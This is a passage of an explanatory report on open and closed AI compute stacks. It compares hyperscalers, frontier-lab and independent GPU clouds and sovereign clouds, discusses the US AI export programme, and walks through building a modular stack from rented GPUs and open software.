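# Open and closed compute stacks for AI: where regional and sovereign clouds fit between hyperscalers and frontier labs

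## The layers of an AI compute stack and the companies that sell them

An AI compute stack is the set of layers needed to train and run AI models. The bottom layer is sites with electric power. These sites house accelerators, the chips built for AI arithmetic, and networks that join the chips into one large machine. System software operates the machine, cloud services rent it out, and models run on top. Training produces a model, and inference is running that model to answer requests. CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a similar stack by its popular name, a "five-layer cake" of energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. Splitting infrastructure into networks, system software and cloud services is useful because different companies lead in each, and buyers can switch suppliers far more easily in some than in others.

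In a closed stack, one supplier, alone or with its partners, provides all of these layers, and the buyer cannot easily replace one and keep the rest. In an open stack, the layers follow public standards or use open-source software, so several suppliers can provide each one. Most stacks are partly open and partly closed. The choice between them used to concern only purchasing departments, but it now concerns governments too, because a handful of American companies supply so much of what is on sale.

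### From the power supply to the model

Engineers size an AI data centre by the power it draws, because the chips use a lot of it and the site may be unable to get enough. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, puts OpenAI's chip fleet at about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough for roughly 1.5 million average American homes. Developers who cannot wait for the grid increasingly build their own generators. *How AI is powered* (2026), from the campaign group Better Data Center Project, counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas plants dedicated to data centres. Some of these plants will never run, but the total suggests how far down the stack AI companies now have to reach.

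No single company leads in data-centre sites. The very large general cloud companies, or hyperscalers, build many of their own. Younger firms that rent out GPUs mostly lease space that a data-centre operator has fitted out for them, according to Analysys Mason's *GPUaaS revenue will quadruple in the next 5 years*, so a company can sell AI capacity without owning a building. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, uses Epoch AI's data to report that more than 60 very large AI data centres were running or under construction in July 2026. They were unevenly spread across countries, and China had three of the top 60.

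Accelerators are the most expensive layer and the most concentrated. Nvidia leads with its graphics processors (GPUs), which turned out to suit AI, and AMD sells the nearest general alternative. Google and Amazon design their own chips, the TPU and Trainium, mainly for their own data centres. In China, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed. The American designers rely chiefly on TSMC in Taiwan to manufacture their chips, so a buyer who splits an order between Nvidia and AMD still depends on one manufacturer. TSMC earns about a third of its revenue from AI chips (Morgan 2026, *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues*).

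The hyperscalers are Nvidia's biggest customers and its most serious competitors. In the June quarter of 2026 the five largest cloud operators spent $181.5 billion on property and equipment, 87% more than a year earlier. Nvidia received 26.8 cents of each dollar, down from 33.2 cents three quarters earlier, according to Chen (2026), in *Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia*. The hyperscalers' own chips may explain some of the drop, but the same budget pays for land, buildings and power equipment, and the ratio does not separate these. Google has gone furthest with its own designs. At the end of 2025 it had the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100s (a 2022 GPU that analysts use as a common unit), a quarter of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google's own chips, called TPUs, accounted for almost 4 million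 of those. The other hyperscalers had bought most of their AI computing power from Nvidia.

Networks matter more for AI than for most computing. A large training run spreads one model over thousands of accelerators, and after every small step the chips must pool their results before any of them can continue. A chip waiting for data sits idle while its owner still pays for it. Adrian Wong, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, says in Computer Weekly's *Weighing the trade-offs of neoclouds and sovereign clouds* that with a badly tuned network "you're starving your GPUs." Within a rack, Nvidia joins its GPUs with its own NVLink. Between racks, operators choose either InfiniBand, which in practice means buying from Nvidia again, or Ethernet, the ordinary standard for computer networks, for which Broadcom, Arista, Cisco and Nvidia all sell equipment. Google connects its TPUs with its own network.

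System software comes in several tiers. Libraries at the lowest tier turn mathematical operations into instructions for a particular chip. Nvidia's libraries, called CUDA, run only on Nvidia GPUs, and AMD's counterpart is ROCm. Most AI researchers rarely use either directly. They write in a framework, usually PyTorch, which calls CUDA or ROCm for them. PyTorch began at Meta and now belongs to a foundation. A scheduler then decides which job gets which machines. Slurm does this on scientific supercomputers and many AI clusters, while Kubernetes, which Google released in 2014, does it for much of the ordinary web. PyTorch, Slurm and Kubernetes are open source, but the core of CUDA is proprietary. Nearly two decades of code tuned to CUDA give customers a reason to stay with Nvidia even when a rival chip costs less.

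Cloud providers rent all of this to customers. The most basic offering, infrastructure as a service, consists of machines and storage. Platform as a service adds databases, development tools and ready-made AI services such as Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, which let customers use a model without managing GPUs. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud lead in both. Smaller providers often rent out only machines. Wong complains that customers of GPU-rental firms start with "a blank page" if they have no specialists of their own.

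Models are the top layer of the stack. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable ones, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Customers use their best models over the internet and cannot download them. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on owned or rented machines, but open-weight models have lagged the best closed models by about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). By CSET's count, nine of the ten highest-quality open models come from Chinese developers. A European ministry that wants to keep a model on its own servers may well find that the strongest candidates are Chinese.

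### What "open" can mean

Suppliers and ministers both praise open stacks, but they often mean different things by "open". It can mean that the buyer can replace one layer and keep the others. It can mean that anyone can read the standards and source code and build on them. Or it can mean only that any paying customer can use the stack, whereas some companies keep their machines for themselves. The usual definition combines the first two meanings, on the assumption that publishing a standard attracts rival suppliers. It often does, as with Ethernet, but not always.

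Open specifications and source code can still leave buyers largely dependent on one company. A trade association publishes the InfiniBand specification, so in principle any firm can make the equipment, but buyers have had almost no alternative to Nvidia since it bought Mellanox, the main manufacturer, in 2020. Similarly, AMD publishes most of the source code for ROCm, but the software is still for AMD's chips.

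Anyone with a Google Cloud account can rent Google's TPUs, and JAX, the framework Google's own researchers use to program them, is open source. But a customer who rents a TPU gets the chip, its network and the surrounding cloud from a single company. This is starting to change for the largest buyers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that Anthropic, which had previously rented TPUs, planned to buy a large number of them in 2026. Smaller customers cannot yet buy them.

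Meta is the reverse case. It started PyTorch, and through the Open Compute Project it has published server and rack designs that other companies use. But as of early 2026 Meta had no cloud division, as Epoch AI points out, and outside customers could not rent machines in its data centres.

Ordinary purchases also mix open and closed layers. A company that rents Nvidia GPUs from a specialist provider and runs PyTorch and Kubernetes on them has what most people would call an open stack. It can change providers with moderate effort, but changing chips is much harder because everything from the GPU to the network cable may come from Nvidia. A company that calls an open-weight model through Amazon Bedrock is using a model it could run anywhere, through a service that only Amazon sells. Calling either stack open or closed is of little use to a buyer without specifying which layer is meant and in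 what sense.

### Four kinds of supplier

Hyperscalers sell the widest range, from bare machines to finished AI services. The term usually means AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, but Epoch AI also includes Oracle and Meta. It estimates that these five companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its dataset does not capture every chip, and it compares chips by rated speed rather than by performance on real work, so the upward trend is probably more reliable than the exact shares. Hyperscalers rent out some of this computing power and use some to train their own models and run their own products, such as the systems that choose advertisements at Google and Meta. Epoch AI says it does not know which use is the largest.

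A lab-linked cloud is capacity that one frontier lab owns, has largely reserved, or has had a partner build for it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle (including the Stargate sites) and the GPU specialist CoreWeave, while Anthropic has relied mostly on Amazon and Google. Lab-linked capacity can also serve a lab's competitors. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, acquired the lab xAI in 2026, along with data centres xAI had built for its own models, and now rents part of that capacity to Anthropic and Google. Anthropic accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*), and it can leave from 2027. Labs have also begun to sell cloud services themselves, which makes them both customers and competitors of cloud providers.

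Independent GPU clouds, which the trade press calls neoclouds, make most of their money by renting out accelerators. *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026), from the market-research firm Synergy Research Group, lists CoreWeave, Crusoe, Core Scientific, Lambda, Nebius and Nscale among the leaders and puts the group's 2025 revenue at over $25 billion. Synergy classes OpenAI and Anthropic separately as "platform-centric" providers, which sell access to models and development tools more than to machines.

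A sovereign cloud is sold or run on the promise that only a given state's law governs it. The strength of this promise varies widely. Wong describes sovereignty as a spectrum, and hyperscalers now sell something at most points along it, from AWS's European Sovereign Cloud to equipment that customers install in their own buildings. Computer Weekly reports that Gartner expects spending on sovereign infrastructure services to reach $80 billion in 2026, up 35.6% from 2025. Any such total depends heavily on how strong a promise the analyst requires before counting a service as sovereign.

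The terms "independent", "regional" and "sovereign" describe different facts about a provider, though people often treat them as near-synonyms because all three distinguish it from AWS or Microsoft. Independence concerns who owns the provider and what its main business is. A regional provider has most of its machines and customers in one part of the world. Sovereignty concerns which governments can give the provider orders.

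CoreWeave is an independent cloud provider, but not a regional or sovereign one. It is an American company with customers around the world, and outside the United States it has GPUs in Canada, Sweden, Spain and Norway, according to Computer Weekly. A Swedish hospital that rented GPUs at the Swedish site would keep its data in the country and avoid using a hyperscaler, but its supplier would still answer to American courts and the American government. The Swedish site would resolve concerns about network latency or rules on where data may be stored, but it would do much less to address concerns about the American government.

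Nebius, an independent GPU cloud based in Amsterdam, is harder to classify. Its head office is under Dutch and EU law, which makes it a more natural candidate for a European government than CoreWeave. But it also has data centres in the United States, sells worldwide, lists its shares in New York and uses Nvidia chips. A buyer that wants a sovereign service would therefore still have to ask which legal entity signs the contract, who operates the site, and what happens if the chip supplier's government objects.

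Scaleway, a French provider with regions in Paris, Amsterdam and Warsaw, is a regional cloud that also competes for sovereign business, though it offers GPUs in only one or two data centres within those regions. The AWS European Sovereign Cloud is sold as sovereign and is regional by design, but it belongs to the largest hyperscaler. Microsoft rents capacity from independent GPU clouds and rents it on to its own customers, so a buyer choosing between Microsoft and one of those clouds may end up using the same machines either way.

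### How large the market is, and what the figures cover

Synergy publishes the most widely quoted market shares. It estimates that companies spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure services in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year before. Haranas (2026) reports the breakdown in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, for the trade publication CRN. The market had doubled in eight quarters, and its growth had sped up for twelve quarters in a row.

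| Provider | Share, Q3 2025 | Share, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | 29% | 26% |
| Microsoft Azure | 20% | 19% |
| Google Cloud | 13% | 16% |
| Oracle | 3% | 4% |
| Alibaba Cloud | 4% | 4% |
| SpaceX/xAI | outside the top ten | 3% |
| Anthropic | outside the top ten | 2% |

CoreWeave and Salesforce also had 2% each. SpaceX and Anthropic had never been in Synergy's top ten, and CoreWeave had joined it only at the end of 2025. OpenAI had around 1%, and Nebius was just outside the top twenty.

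The three leaders together held 61%. *Cloud Market Share Trends* (Synergy Research Group, 2025) put their share at 63% a year earlier, after two years of slow gains. Newcomers have therefore taken some share from the leaders as a group, though Google gained three points that year and Amazon accounted for most of the losses. The reversal is small, and in a market growing this fast a company can lose share while adding billions in sales. AWS's revenue rose 39% to $46 billion in the quarter its share fell, according to *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026).

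Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026) counts infrastructure as a service, platform as a service and private clouds that a provider hosts for a single customer. It excludes office software sold by subscription, which probably explains why Google Cloud reported $30.7 billion in revenue, more than the roughly $27 billion implied by a 16% share of $168 billion. Market shares also depend on what each firm counts. For the third quarter of 2025, Omdia's *Global Cloud Infrastructure Spending Hits $102.6 Billion* gave AWS 32%, while Synergy gave it 29% of a market of about $107 billion.

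Synergy's total covers all cloud infrastructure, including the databases and web servers that companies were renting long before ChatGPT, so a 26% share of that market does not measure a share of AI computing. AI is driving the growth, however, and services specific to generative AI grew 165% in the year to the second quarter.

The other is that Synergy counts only sales, so it leaves out machines that a company runs for itself. Google had 16% of cloud sales in the third quarter of 2026 and owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Meta is not in the ranking, yet by Epoch AI's median estimate its main AI lab alone was using the equivalent of about a million H100s at that date. OpenAI, with 1% of sales, was probably the largest user, at 1.7 million. Government supercomputers and banks' own GPU clusters are also missing from the figures. This omission is serious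 for a country deciding whether to build its own capacity, because if it succeeded, that computing would never pass through the market Synergy measures.

Synergy's total may also include some double counting. When Microsoft rents GPUs from an independent cloud and resells them, or when Anthropic pays SpaceX for machines and sells access to the models that run on them, the same hour of computing is sold twice. If Synergy counts both sales, its total overstates the underlying computing capacity, and the newcomers' shares partly reflect their trade with one another.

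Epoch AI concludes that most AI computing power probably goes to users other than the frontier labs, despite the labs' prominence in these rankings. Its median estimates for the five largest AI developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI) add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If Google's 5 million was a quarter of the world total, that total was around 20 million, and the five labs were using less than a third of it. Epoch AI expects the top labs' share to grow. Ordinary buyers, whose choice of stack is at issue here, still account for a large part of the demand.

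### Where the views part

Some advise buyers to take an integrated stack from one large supplier, and the American government wants to export such a "full-stack" package, from chips to applications. Others would build a modular stack from rented GPUs and open software, so that no supplier becomes indispensable. Some governments seek national control of every layer they can reach. France leans that way in its public statements, and President Emmanuel Macron has called for a European preference in public procurement, but France still uses American chips. CSET argues that countries need not choose between full control and full openness, and do better to decide which layers they need to control and depend on others for the rest. These camps disagree about facts as much as values, including which stack does the same work for less money, whether the independent GPU clouds can survive after their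 first large contracts end, and whether a cloud is a safer or riskier supplier when a frontier lab both rents from it and competes with it. Evidence can also help establish how hard it is to switch providers, how likely a foreign government is to cut off access, and how much usable computing the national programmes have delivered.

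## The case for buying an integrated stack from one large supplier

AWS, Microsoft and Google argue that most buyers want working AI and have little interest in assembling it. A large supplier has already made the parts work together, has the money to keep building, and takes responsibility for the whole system when something breaks. The US government makes a similar pitch to other countries, partly because it wants them to settle on American technology before Chinese companies offer an alternative. Some of the features that appeal to the seller and the US government are disadvantages for the buyer, above all that such a stack is hard to leave.

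### How co-design works

Co-design means planning the chip, the network, the compiler (the program that translates a model into instructions for the chip) and the model together. It is useful in AI because neural networks spend most of their time on one operation, multiplying large matrices, and because fetching a number from memory uses far more energy than multiplying it. A good AI chip therefore uses each number many times before fetching another.

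Google's TPU saves trips to memory with a systolic array, a grid of simple units that each multiply two numbers, add the result to a running total and pass data to a neighbour. The first TPU, which Google began using in 2015, had a 256 by 256 grid, or 65,536 units. A number that entered at one edge passed through 256 units, so one trip to memory served 256 multiplications.

A TPU is less flexible than a GPU because it has much less circuitry for deciding what to do next while a program is running. Its compiler, XLA, therefore has to plan the work beforehand, including where each piece of data will sit and when it will move. When a model is too big for one chip, XLA also divides the matrices among many chips and schedules the traffic between them, which it can do well only with information about the network's layout. In its large clusters, Google connects TPUs in a three-dimensional grid,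 with each chip linked directly to six neighbours. Optical switches with tiny movable mirrors join the racks, so operators can change the shape of the grid to suit a model or route around a broken machine.

Model designers also adapt their models to the chip. In several generations of TPU the array was 128 units wide. A matrix with 128 columns fills it in one pass, but one with 130 needs a second pass that uses only two of the array's 128 columns, so over both passes the array does about half the work it could have done. Researchers who know this choose 128 or 256 columns. Google has changed the chip to suit the models as well. Its researchers found that neural networks tolerate imprecise numbers as long as the numbers can be very large or very small, so its engineers built a 16-bit format called bfloat16 into the TPU. It halves memory use and network traffic compared with the usual 32-bit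 format, and Nvidia, AMD and Intel later adopted it.

Amazon has a looser version of the same arrangement. Its chip design subsidiary, Annapurna Labs, which it bought in 2015, makes Trainium, which also uses systolic arrays. Amazon joins 64 Trainium2 chips into one large server with its own links, connects the servers with its own network, and supplies a compiler that accepts models written in PyTorch or JAX. While Google can settle questions about chips and low-level code inside one company, Amazon's most important model partner is a customer, Anthropic, whose engineers write low-level code for Trainium and advise Amazon on chip design.

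Customers who call a model such as Gemini or Claude benefit from this work without knowing about it. Those who train a model on rented TPUs get some of the benefit, but they must first replace any code written for CUDA. An unusual model may also run badly on hardware that Google built around its own models. Google decides how much of its saving to pass on in its prices.

The co-design argument favours Google much more than Microsoft, which has relied mainly on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia also plans its GPUs, NVLink and CUDA together, and it sells the result to independent GPU clouds on much the same terms as to large ones. Co-design is a good reason to buy a chip, its network and its low-level software from one company, but a weaker reason to buy the cloud, the database and the model there too.

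### Operating cash and a single point of contact

Hyperscalers can build data centres with surplus cash from their other businesses, such as advertising, retail and office software. A company without that surplus has to borrow, often with its GPUs or a customer's contract as security. If it borrows $1 billion at 10%, it owes $100 million in interest in the first year whether or not anyone rents the machines. When demand drops, the borrower may have to sell the company or stop building, while the hyperscaler earns less that quarter and keeps the service running.

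The surplus is very large, but it no longer covers all of the hyperscalers' spending. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wrote in March 2026 that American hyperscalers were expected to invest $650 billion in AI that year. Oracle's spending has exceeded its operating cash, and Oracle, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon all sold large bond issues in the autumn of 2025. The surplus is still a real advantage for a buyer signing a five-year contract, since Amazon could lose money on AI for years and remain solvent, but hyperscalers now fund a smaller share of their spending from cash.

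One argument for an integrated stack is that a single supplier is accountable when something goes wrong. Suppose a training job starts running at half speed. The cause could be a failing GPU, a loose cable, a driver update or a badly configured scheduler. A buyer who bought these parts of the stack from four suppliers needs an engineer who can work out which one to call, and each supplier has some reason to suspect the others. A hospital or a small ministry may have no such engineer. With an integrated stack, it files one complaint and the supplier's engineers find the cause. However, standard cloud contracts usually compensate for an outage with credit on later bills, which is worth far less than a week of lost work.

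Even critics of the American export programme accept that full-stack packages suit less experienced customers, who would struggle to put a system together themselves (Winter-Levy and Tawil, *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Just Security, 2026). Amit Eyal Govrin, who analyses sovereign AI for theCUBE Research and runs a software company, Agentcy Labs, disagrees. In SiliconANGLE's *Sovereign or not?* (2026), he argues that no enterprise should depend on an outsider for something as central as AI. When he sold AI agents at an earlier company, customers were afraid of the product because they liked it. The more they used it, the less control they had over their costs, and the vendor could change its prices. Govrin has a product to sell to people who agree with him, but his customers' questions, such as whether they would have to start from scratch if they left, are the right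 ones for anyone considering an integrated stack. They matter more to a firm that builds its business on AI than to an office that wants help summarising letters, which can accept more dependence.

### Local versions for governments

Hyperscalers have responded to governments' worries about American control by selling local versions of their clouds. In January 2026 Amazon opened the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, with its first site in the German state of Brandenburg. It is physically separate from the rest of AWS and has its own accounts and billing. German companies with European managers run it, and staff who live in the EU operate it. Amazon says it can keep running if its connection to the rest of the world is cut, and authorised staff in the EU have access to a copy of the source code for that purpose. But Amazon still owns the companies, and the cloud opened with about 90 services,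 compared with more than 200 in AWS as a whole.

Microsoft runs its Sovereign Public Cloud in its existing European data centres, and Microsoft staff living in Europe approve and monitor any remote access by engineers elsewhere. For customers who want a local owner, it licenses its software to Bleu, a French company owned by Orange and Capgemini, and Delos Cloud, a German subsidiary of SAP that serves public authorities. Google has a similar partnership in France with the defence company Thales, which controls their joint company, S3NS. Google also sells a version of its cloud that runs with no connection to Google or the internet, and the German armed forces' IT company ordered it in 2025.

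| Service | Owner | Operator | Who writes the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Amazon, through German companies | AWS staff living in the EU | Amazon |
| Microsoft Sovereign Public Cloud | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Bleu (France) | Orange and Capgemini | Bleu | Microsoft |
| Delos Cloud (Germany) | SAP | Delos Cloud | Microsoft |
| S3NS (France) | Thales, in partnership with Google | S3NS | Google |
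| Google's disconnected cloud | Usually the customer or a partner | The customer or a partner | Google |

The owner and operator vary across the table, but the last column always lists an American company. Bleu's French staff can refuse an order from Washington, but they cannot write new versions of Azure themselves, and a cloud without security updates becomes unsafe fairly quickly. Bleu and S3NS therefore give a buyer a good deal of protection against foreign courts reading its data, but in a complete break with the United States they would mainly give it time to prepare. Whether each service would meet the EU's proposed sovereignty rules is a separate legal question.

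This may be a sensible trade-off for many European agencies, which keep tools their staff already know and avoid a migration that could take years. The French and German partnerships are also the closest available compromise between an integrated stack and national control. Their drawback is that a locally owned operator with one technology supplier has little bargaining power when the licence comes up for renewal.

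### The American export programme

The US government began promoting the integrated stack abroad in July 2025, when President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025). He told the Department of Commerce to invite groups of companies to propose "full-stack" packages and to support the best ones with federal loans, guarantees, insurance and diplomacy. The aim is to extend American leadership and reduce other countries' dependence on adversaries' technology. William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade, argued in the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) that American leadership in AI depends on exporting it to allies. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our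 Economy, and Beat China* lists other hoped-for benefits, including manufacturing jobs, national security and making American AI the global default.

Trump's order defines the stack differently from how most engineers do. Its five layers are hardware (which includes cloud services and networking), data pipelines, models, security and applications. Power is not included, although companies may mention it in their proposals. *America's AI Export Strategy*, a friendly critique from New York University's Development Research Institute, recommends adding telecoms. According to Hyperdimensional's *Don't Overthink "The AI Stack"*, the definition puzzled people inside and outside the government. The call for proposals was due in October 2025 but came out in April 2026, after what Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) describes as delays and occasional confusion.

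The call for proposals in the Federal Register (2026) requires a consortium to cover all five layers and name one American "anchor member" as its leader. Commerce presumes that a package has enough American content if at least 51% of the value of its hardware comes from manufacturing in the United States. Packages built on accelerators that TSMC makes in Taiwan could struggle to reach that share, but falling short does not disqualify them. The rules on models are stricter. Americans must own at least 51% of the company behind a closed model, while an American firm can qualify a foreign open-weight model by deploying and supporting it. Commerce will not accept open-weight models from China or other "countries of concern". This excludes most of the best open models, which many buyers without a frontier budget would want to run.

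The conditions bind sellers more than buyers, and on paper "full-stack" exports are more modular than the name suggests. A foreign ministry can buy just one or two layers of a package. In exceptional cases, the US Commerce Department will also let a "National Champion Enterprise", a leading foreign firm, supply the largest share of the hardware or the models for a package sold in its home country. A national AI company could in principle provide the model while American companies provided the rest.

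Companies had submitted 78 applications by the deadline at the end of June 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department chose 33 consortia for the scheme, which it had by then renamed the American SI Exports Program, with SI standing for "Super Intelligence". Prokerala's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) lists 19 anchor companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, because several lead more than one consortium. Armada (2026), another of the leaders, describes itself as a "Sovereign SI Infrastructure company", an example of how broadly the word "sovereign" is now used.

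Salesforce's package shows what a buyer might receive. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export 'Super Intelligence'*, reports that it combines Salesforce's cloud architecture on American infrastructure, data tools from Informatica, models from Salesforce and others, and software for running AI agents. This is a business-software subscription that includes the underlying computing, so a country that wants its own data centre would need a different package.

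American officials include selected consortia on the list they show foreign buyers, introduce them to foreign governments, and give them priority when they apply for export licences or federal finance. Selection does not come with a contract or guarantee a licence or finance. Commerce can also support a consortium's competitors, and it set no limit on the number of packages.

Federal finance is modest next to private spending. IFP puts the combined authority of the two main lenders, the Development Finance Corporation and the Export-Import Bank, at about $305 billion over six years, for projects of every kind. That is less than half of what it expected hyperscalers to spend on AI in 2026. For a company like Microsoft, the introductions and faster licences are probably worth more than the loans, which could matter more to a smaller supplier or a poor country.

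Since 30 November, Commerce has let companies that have found a specific foreign opportunity apply as a group and supply only the layers the deal requires. This suits a buyer who has a data centre and wants American models in it, so the programme is now a weaker argument for buying everything from one place.

IFP would go further towards integration in one respect. For countries that are not close allies, it wants Commerce to favour cloud services operated by American companies over hardware sales. Such services can start quickly from existing data centres and grow with demand. They also let the American provider check its customers' identities and cut them off if necessary. IFP praises them for tying commercial success to "long-term dependence on American infrastructure". The US government already worries about who uses its chips remotely, and in November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and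 Security (2026) announced a rule against evading chip restrictions through data centres in third countries. A foreign minister would see the same features as drawbacks. IFP recognises this, and for countries that object it recommends local data centres and confidential computing, which protects data even while a chip is processing it.

### Whether the programme adds any sales

Winter-Levy and Tawil think the programme will mostly take credit for deals that American firms would have closed anyway. They judge it by additionality, meaning whether federal support changes the outcome. The first project that officials marketed under the programme was an AI data centre in South Korea, a close ally that needed little persuading because it has a strong technology industry and existing American suppliers. They also criticise Commerce for naming no target countries and spending fewer than 70 words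 explaining its four selection criteria. They want Commerce to publish a list of priority markets, ask applicants exactly what is blocking a deal, and check whether the programme's tools would remove the obstacle.

They also think the US government's name on a package can do harm. France put its national Health Data Hub on Microsoft Azure, fought for years over possible American access to the data, and then moved it to a French supplier. The Azure arrangement had no federal branding, and a package that comes with an American commercial diplomat gives opponents an easier target.

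Other policy researchers had recommended a similar focus before the rules existed. CNAS (2025), a Washington security think tank, wanted public money to support exports that the market would not deliver, especially in "swing markets" where private firms may invest too little. IFP names Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia as candidates, and advises against subsidising sales to the European Union and the Gulf, where American firms are already strong.

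The closest thing to an official reply came in July, when David Fogel, a Commerce official, said that the 78 applications were three times what the department had expected, according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026), from the news agency IANS. That is evidence that companies want the government's help, but not that they need it, since even a firm with a nearly finished deal has good reason to ask for a faster licence. Officials also told IANS that they were short of staff for the work, which makes it harder to justify spending their time on friendly markets.

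The rules themselves contain a better defence. Commerce wrote that a proposal would generally have a stronger case where American engagement could "materially influence decisions" between American technology and that of a country of concern. This is a version of the additionality test, though Commerce left applicants to make the case and kept the freedom to approve packages for any market. Designation also commits no money, so approving an unnecessary package costs little until somebody asks for a loan. The route for single deals should also help, because officials can examine an actual buyer and obstacle.

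Winter-Levy and Tawil admit that their own test is hard to apply. The deals that most need public support are also the most likely to end up as expensive, little-used projects, and the countries where China is a serious competitor are the most eager to keep both American and Chinese suppliers. IFP cites a 1-gigawatt data centre that Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 planned in Kenya, which had reportedly stalled, as a warning against building ahead of demand. It wants Commerce to track how soon data centres open, how much customers use them and whether they renew their contracts. Those figures would show whether customers value what they bought, but to show additionality, Commerce would also have to record what each buyer was planning to do before the American offer.

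## The case for a modular stack built on rented GPUs and open software

A buyer that does not want one company to supply its whole AI system can rent GPUs from a specialist provider and run open-source software and an open-weight model on them. Independent GPU clouds recommend this, as do many developers of open-source AI software and the chipmakers AMD and Broadcom, which don't run clouds. They argue that the buyer can choose among several suppliers at each layer, get new chips sooner, and leave a supplier that raises its prices or falls behind. Most of them have something to sell, but much of what they claim can be checked.

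STL Partners' *Navigating AI Infrastructure* counts more than 130 companies that rent out GPUs. The consultancy considers them more willing than hyperscalers to adapt a service to a partner. Lambda, for example, works with the telecoms company SK Telecom in South Korea. A similar arrangement could suit a country that wants computing nearby but has few GPU specialists.

The claim about speed was stronger a few years ago. *Neoclouds vs. Hyperscalers* (Bajarin, 2025) reports that during the GPU shortage that followed ChatGPT, independent clouds set up clusters in weeks when hyperscalers needed months. Bajarin already thought this advantage was shrinking as the hyperscalers secured their own supply. A year later, *The AI Cloud Stack* (Bajarin, 2026) still listed speed, available GPUs and access to power among the independents' strengths. But the independents were not among the named lead customers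 for the newest alternative to Nvidia, AMD's MI455X accelerator. When AMD began shipping it in volume in the third quarter of 2026, its chief executive, Lisa Su, named Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, according to *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026).

### Building one stack, step by step

Suppose a translation agency wants a model to draft legal translations. Its clients forbid it to send their documents to a frontier lab, and it wants to fine-tune the model on its past work.

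The agency starts by renting a server with eight Nvidia GPUs. It can pay by the hour or reserve machines for a year or more. Many companies rent out the same GPU, so the agency can change providers once any reservation ends, but it will have to copy its data across. It cannot mix suppliers inside the server, because the GPUs, NVLink and CUDA come as a set, and a move to AMD would replace all three.

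Next it needs a scheduler. For the extra training it can use Slurm. An engineer submits a job that needs eight GPUs for twelve hours, and Slurm queues it until all eight are free, because a training job cannot start with some of its GPUs missing. Kubernetes is better for the finished translation service, which has to run all day. The engineer specifies that two copies should always be running, and if a machine fails, Kubernetes starts a new copy on another. Both programs run on almost any provider's machines, but each cloud has its own storage, network and login arrangements, so an engineer would have to rewrite those settings after a move.

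The training runs in PyTorch. The model reads a passage from an old contract and predicts the translation, and PyTorch works out how much each parameter contributed to the error and adjusts it slightly. The same code runs on Nvidia and AMD GPUs with few changes, unless it includes custom CUDA code. PyTorch is the hardest piece of software in this stack to replace, because switching to JAX would mean rewriting the training code and giving up many tools. The agency depends on PyTorch more than on its cloud provider, but under PyTorch's open-source licence, no vendor can start charging for it or take it away.

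An inference server then runs the trained model for many users at once. The most popular open-source one is vLLM, which began at the University of California, Berkeley. A language model writes a fragment of a word at a time, and the server keeps intermediate results for all the earlier text in GPU memory. Older servers set aside enough memory for the longest answer each user might need, and most of it stayed empty. vLLM assigns memory in small blocks as the text grows, so the same GPU can serve more people. vLLM and its main open-source rival, SGLang, both accept requests in the format OpenAI uses for its models, so the agency can switch servers with very little change to its application, though its engineers would have to tune the new server for speed.

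Finally, the agency chooses a model. It could replace the model later without anyone's permission, but it would take real work to download another, repeat the extra training and have its translators check the results.

The size of the model limits the choice. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even if each one takes up only half a byte, the model needs 1.4 terabytes of memory. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 GPUs has 0.64 terabytes, so the agency would need at least three, connected by a fast network, to run the model. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kimi K3 uses only 16 of its 896 "experts", or sub-networks, at a time. This reduces the arithmetic but saves little memory, because the next word may need different experts.

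Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines, has 975 billion parameters, or about 0.49 terabytes at the same precision, so it would fit on one server. Tunguz (2026), an investor, lists it among that month's open releases. It has a standard open-source licence, Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use with few conditions. Kimi K3 has its own licence, which a company should have a lawyer read first.

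An open model is also of little use until open software can run it. Before releasing the weights of its K3 model, Moonshot AI said in *Kimi K3* (2026) that it was working with inference companies and open-source maintainers. It then published some of its infrastructure code with the weights, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). Developers of less prominent models may not do this, and their users can wait longer for good support.

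### What CoreWeave and Nebius add to bare machines

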